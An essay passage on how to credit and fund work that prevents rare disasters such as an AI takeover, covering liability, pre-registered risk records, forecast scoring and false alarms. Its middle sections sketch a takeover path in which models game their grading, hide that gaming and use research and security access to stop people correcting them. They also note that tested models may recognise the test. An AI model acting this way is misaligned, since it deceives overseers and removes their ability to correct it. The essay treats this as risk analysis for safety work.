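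Those awards also show how a good story can sway a panel. Both men may deserve the award based on what was known when they acted, but "saved the world" is a claim about what their actions achieved, and it is doubtful in both cases. Aiyer and colleagues found that outcomes still affect people who think they shouldn't count, so a panel would do better to judge a file that leaves out the outcome. This is possible for a minor incident that few people remember. But a global catastrophe might leave no panel, and any judges would know whether one had happened.

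Liability and insurance reward a company for reducing the damages it expects to pay. They work well for fires and car accidents, where insurers see many similar cases. Suppose a safeguard cuts a site's annual risk of a loss from 10% to 5%. Comparing one year's losses at 430 sites with the safeguard and 430 similar sites without it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurers have no comparable data on AI takeovers, so they can't measure a safeguard's effect this way.

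A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and it would pay only a tenth of what removing the risk is worth. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. A court would need to estimate that larger risk, which is hard for the same reasons it is hard to judge a risk in advance. Liability can also lead companies to overspend on protection from lawsuits, as it did with Y2K.

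For AI safety, funders should probably rely mainly on estimates of expected risk reduction, check them with controlled tests where possible, and add bounties for precursors because they cost little. Liability can deal with harms that companies can pay for. How to divide credit among several contributors, and whether people should be able to buy and sell it, are separate questions.

### What to write down beforehand

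A later judge can give fair credit only if somebody recorded what the work was supposed to prevent. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

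This warning is more specific than most because it gives a mechanism and a deadline of November 2029. But "high" could mean 10% or 60%, and it is unclear whether the estimate already accounts for safety work done in those three years. A remark in a public lecture need not settle these details, but if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, anyone judging whether safety researchers deserve credit will need them. The entries in this table are invented to show what a usable record could look like and are not Christiano's views.

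| What to record | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| The path to disaster | Models learn to game their grading, then to hide it; companies let them run research and security; the models use that access to stop people from correcting them |
| The probability with and without the work | 30% by November 2029 if training methods stay the same, 20% if a named research programme goes ahead |
| Early signs | By the end of 2027, more capable models hide their gaming more often than weaker ones |
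| What would show the threat was never real | Very capable models trained on flawed grading stop gaming it, although nobody has tried to prevent it |

Without such a record, we would learn very little from the absence of a takeover. Suppose one person puts the risk of a takeover within three years at 30% and another puts it at 1%. Three years without a takeover are only 1.4 times as likely if the second person is right as if the first is. If the first had said 60%, the ratio would be 2.5.

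Early signs can be much more informative than years without a takeover, and they come sooner. Suppose there is an 80% chance that models will increasingly hide their gaming by the end of 2027 if the threat is real, and a 20% chance if it is not. Someone who starts out 30% confident that the threat is real should move to 63% if the sign appears and to about 10% if it does not. The absence of the sign would favour the sceptic by four to one, compared with 1.4 to one for three years without a takeover.

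The last entry in the table is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether safety work averted a threat or the threat was never real. If models in ordinary use stop gaming their grading, either explanation is possible. The test therefore has to use models trained without the new safety methods, in a setting where their misbehaviour can do no harm. If these models didn't misbehave, some doubt would remain, because they might have recognised the test.

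The record should also be dated and given to somebody else, because a researcher who privately makes twenty predictions can later publish only the one that came true. If publishing the path to disaster would help an attacker, an outside organisation can hold the document unpublished. People should be free to revise their estimates as they learn more, provided the earlier versions stay on file.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

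The most important number in the record is the probability of disaster without the work, but nobody can check it once the work goes ahead. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk with a safeguard is 10%, but one thinks the risk without it would be 60% and the other thinks 11%. The first believes the safeguard removes 50 percentage points of risk, and the second believes it removes one. Once the company adopts the safeguard, the two forecasters will have identical records whatever happens. We can use scoring to judge whether the 10% was reasonable, but the credit depends on the estimate of risk without the safeguard.

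Comparing cases in which people acted with cases in which they did not can mislead, because people tend to act when they see danger. Suppose half of all situations are dangerous, with a 20% chance of disaster that a safeguard cuts to 10%, and the other half are safe. If people adopt the safeguard in 90% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the safe ones, disaster follows in 9% of the cases with the safeguard and only 2% of the cases without it. A forecaster who correctly predicted both figures would make the safeguard look harmful, although it halves the risk in every dangerous situation.

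Choosing by lottery removes this bias. A company could randomly select which of its internal AI projects get an extra check and score forecasts for both groups. If it skips the check in only 5% of projects, it can count each of those scores twenty times so that forecasters take them seriously. Random selection is acceptable when the worst result is a spoiled experiment, but not when deciding whether to protect the public from a catastrophe.

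For catastrophes, forecasters can make predictions about laboratory versions of the problem, where researchers can test what happens both with and without the preventive action. They can also predict the steps that come before any decision to act, such as whether AI models will learn to hide their gaming. Someone with a good record on these questions deserves more trust on the question nobody can score, though perhaps not much more, since judging how a model behaves in a test is a different skill from judging whether it could take over a country. Another option is to ask forecasters what an independent panel will conclude five years later. Their answers can be scored, but the scoring rewards them for guessing which views will be fashionable among experts.

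### Honest false alarms

Most warnings about rare disasters should turn out to be wrong. Suppose it costs $100,000 to investigate a warning, the disaster would cost $1 billion, and 1% of warnings are correct. Investigating 100 warnings costs $10 million and on average prevents one disaster, if each correct warning comes in time. An organisation that receives only correct warnings is almost certainly missing many others.

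Paying only for confirmed threats would discourage people from reporting unlikely ones. Suppose an employee gets $10,000 if a warning proves correct and, if it does not, suffers embarrassment as bad as losing $1,000. Speaking up is worthwhile for the employee only if the chance of being right is above 9%, so the employee will keep quiet about every 1% risk, even though each is worth $10 million to investigate.

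A rule that pays employees only for warnings about confirmed threats would also reward the wrong people. If managers act on a warning and nothing happens, the threat may never be confirmed, so the employee who gave the warning gets nothing. The bonuses would go mainly to people whose warnings were ignored.

A better rule would pay a modest fixed amount for a warning that sets out its evidence, gives a probability and explains what would show it is wrong. It would penalize people only for exaggerating or for sticking to a warning after the evidence has changed. By this standard, the experts who thought a swine flu pandemic possible but unlikely in March 1976 did nothing wrong, while the health secretary's forecast of a million deaths deserved a penalty. David Sencer, who had recommended the vaccine, lost his job as director of the CDC in 1977. The next director would have learned more from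 a review of the decision to go ahead in October than from his dismissal.

Organisations that receive many warnings can also score the probabilities, but the choice of score matters when the risks are small. The commonly used Brier score penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters who believe a risk is 5% expect a penalty of 0.0475 for saying so and 0.0499 for saying 0.1%, so they have almost no reason to mention the danger. A logarithmic score sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With this score, saying 0.1% instead of 5% raises the expected penalty from 0.20 to 0.35.

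A prediction can be scored only if acting on the warning doesn't change whether it comes true. People who raise an alarm should therefore make some claims that others can check without waiting for the disaster, such as what a particular test will show. Disproving an alarm should bring the same reward as confirming one. Kraft's tests of its factory controllers before Y2K could have saved other companies a lot of pointless checking, but in 1999 hardly anybody had a reason to look for such results.
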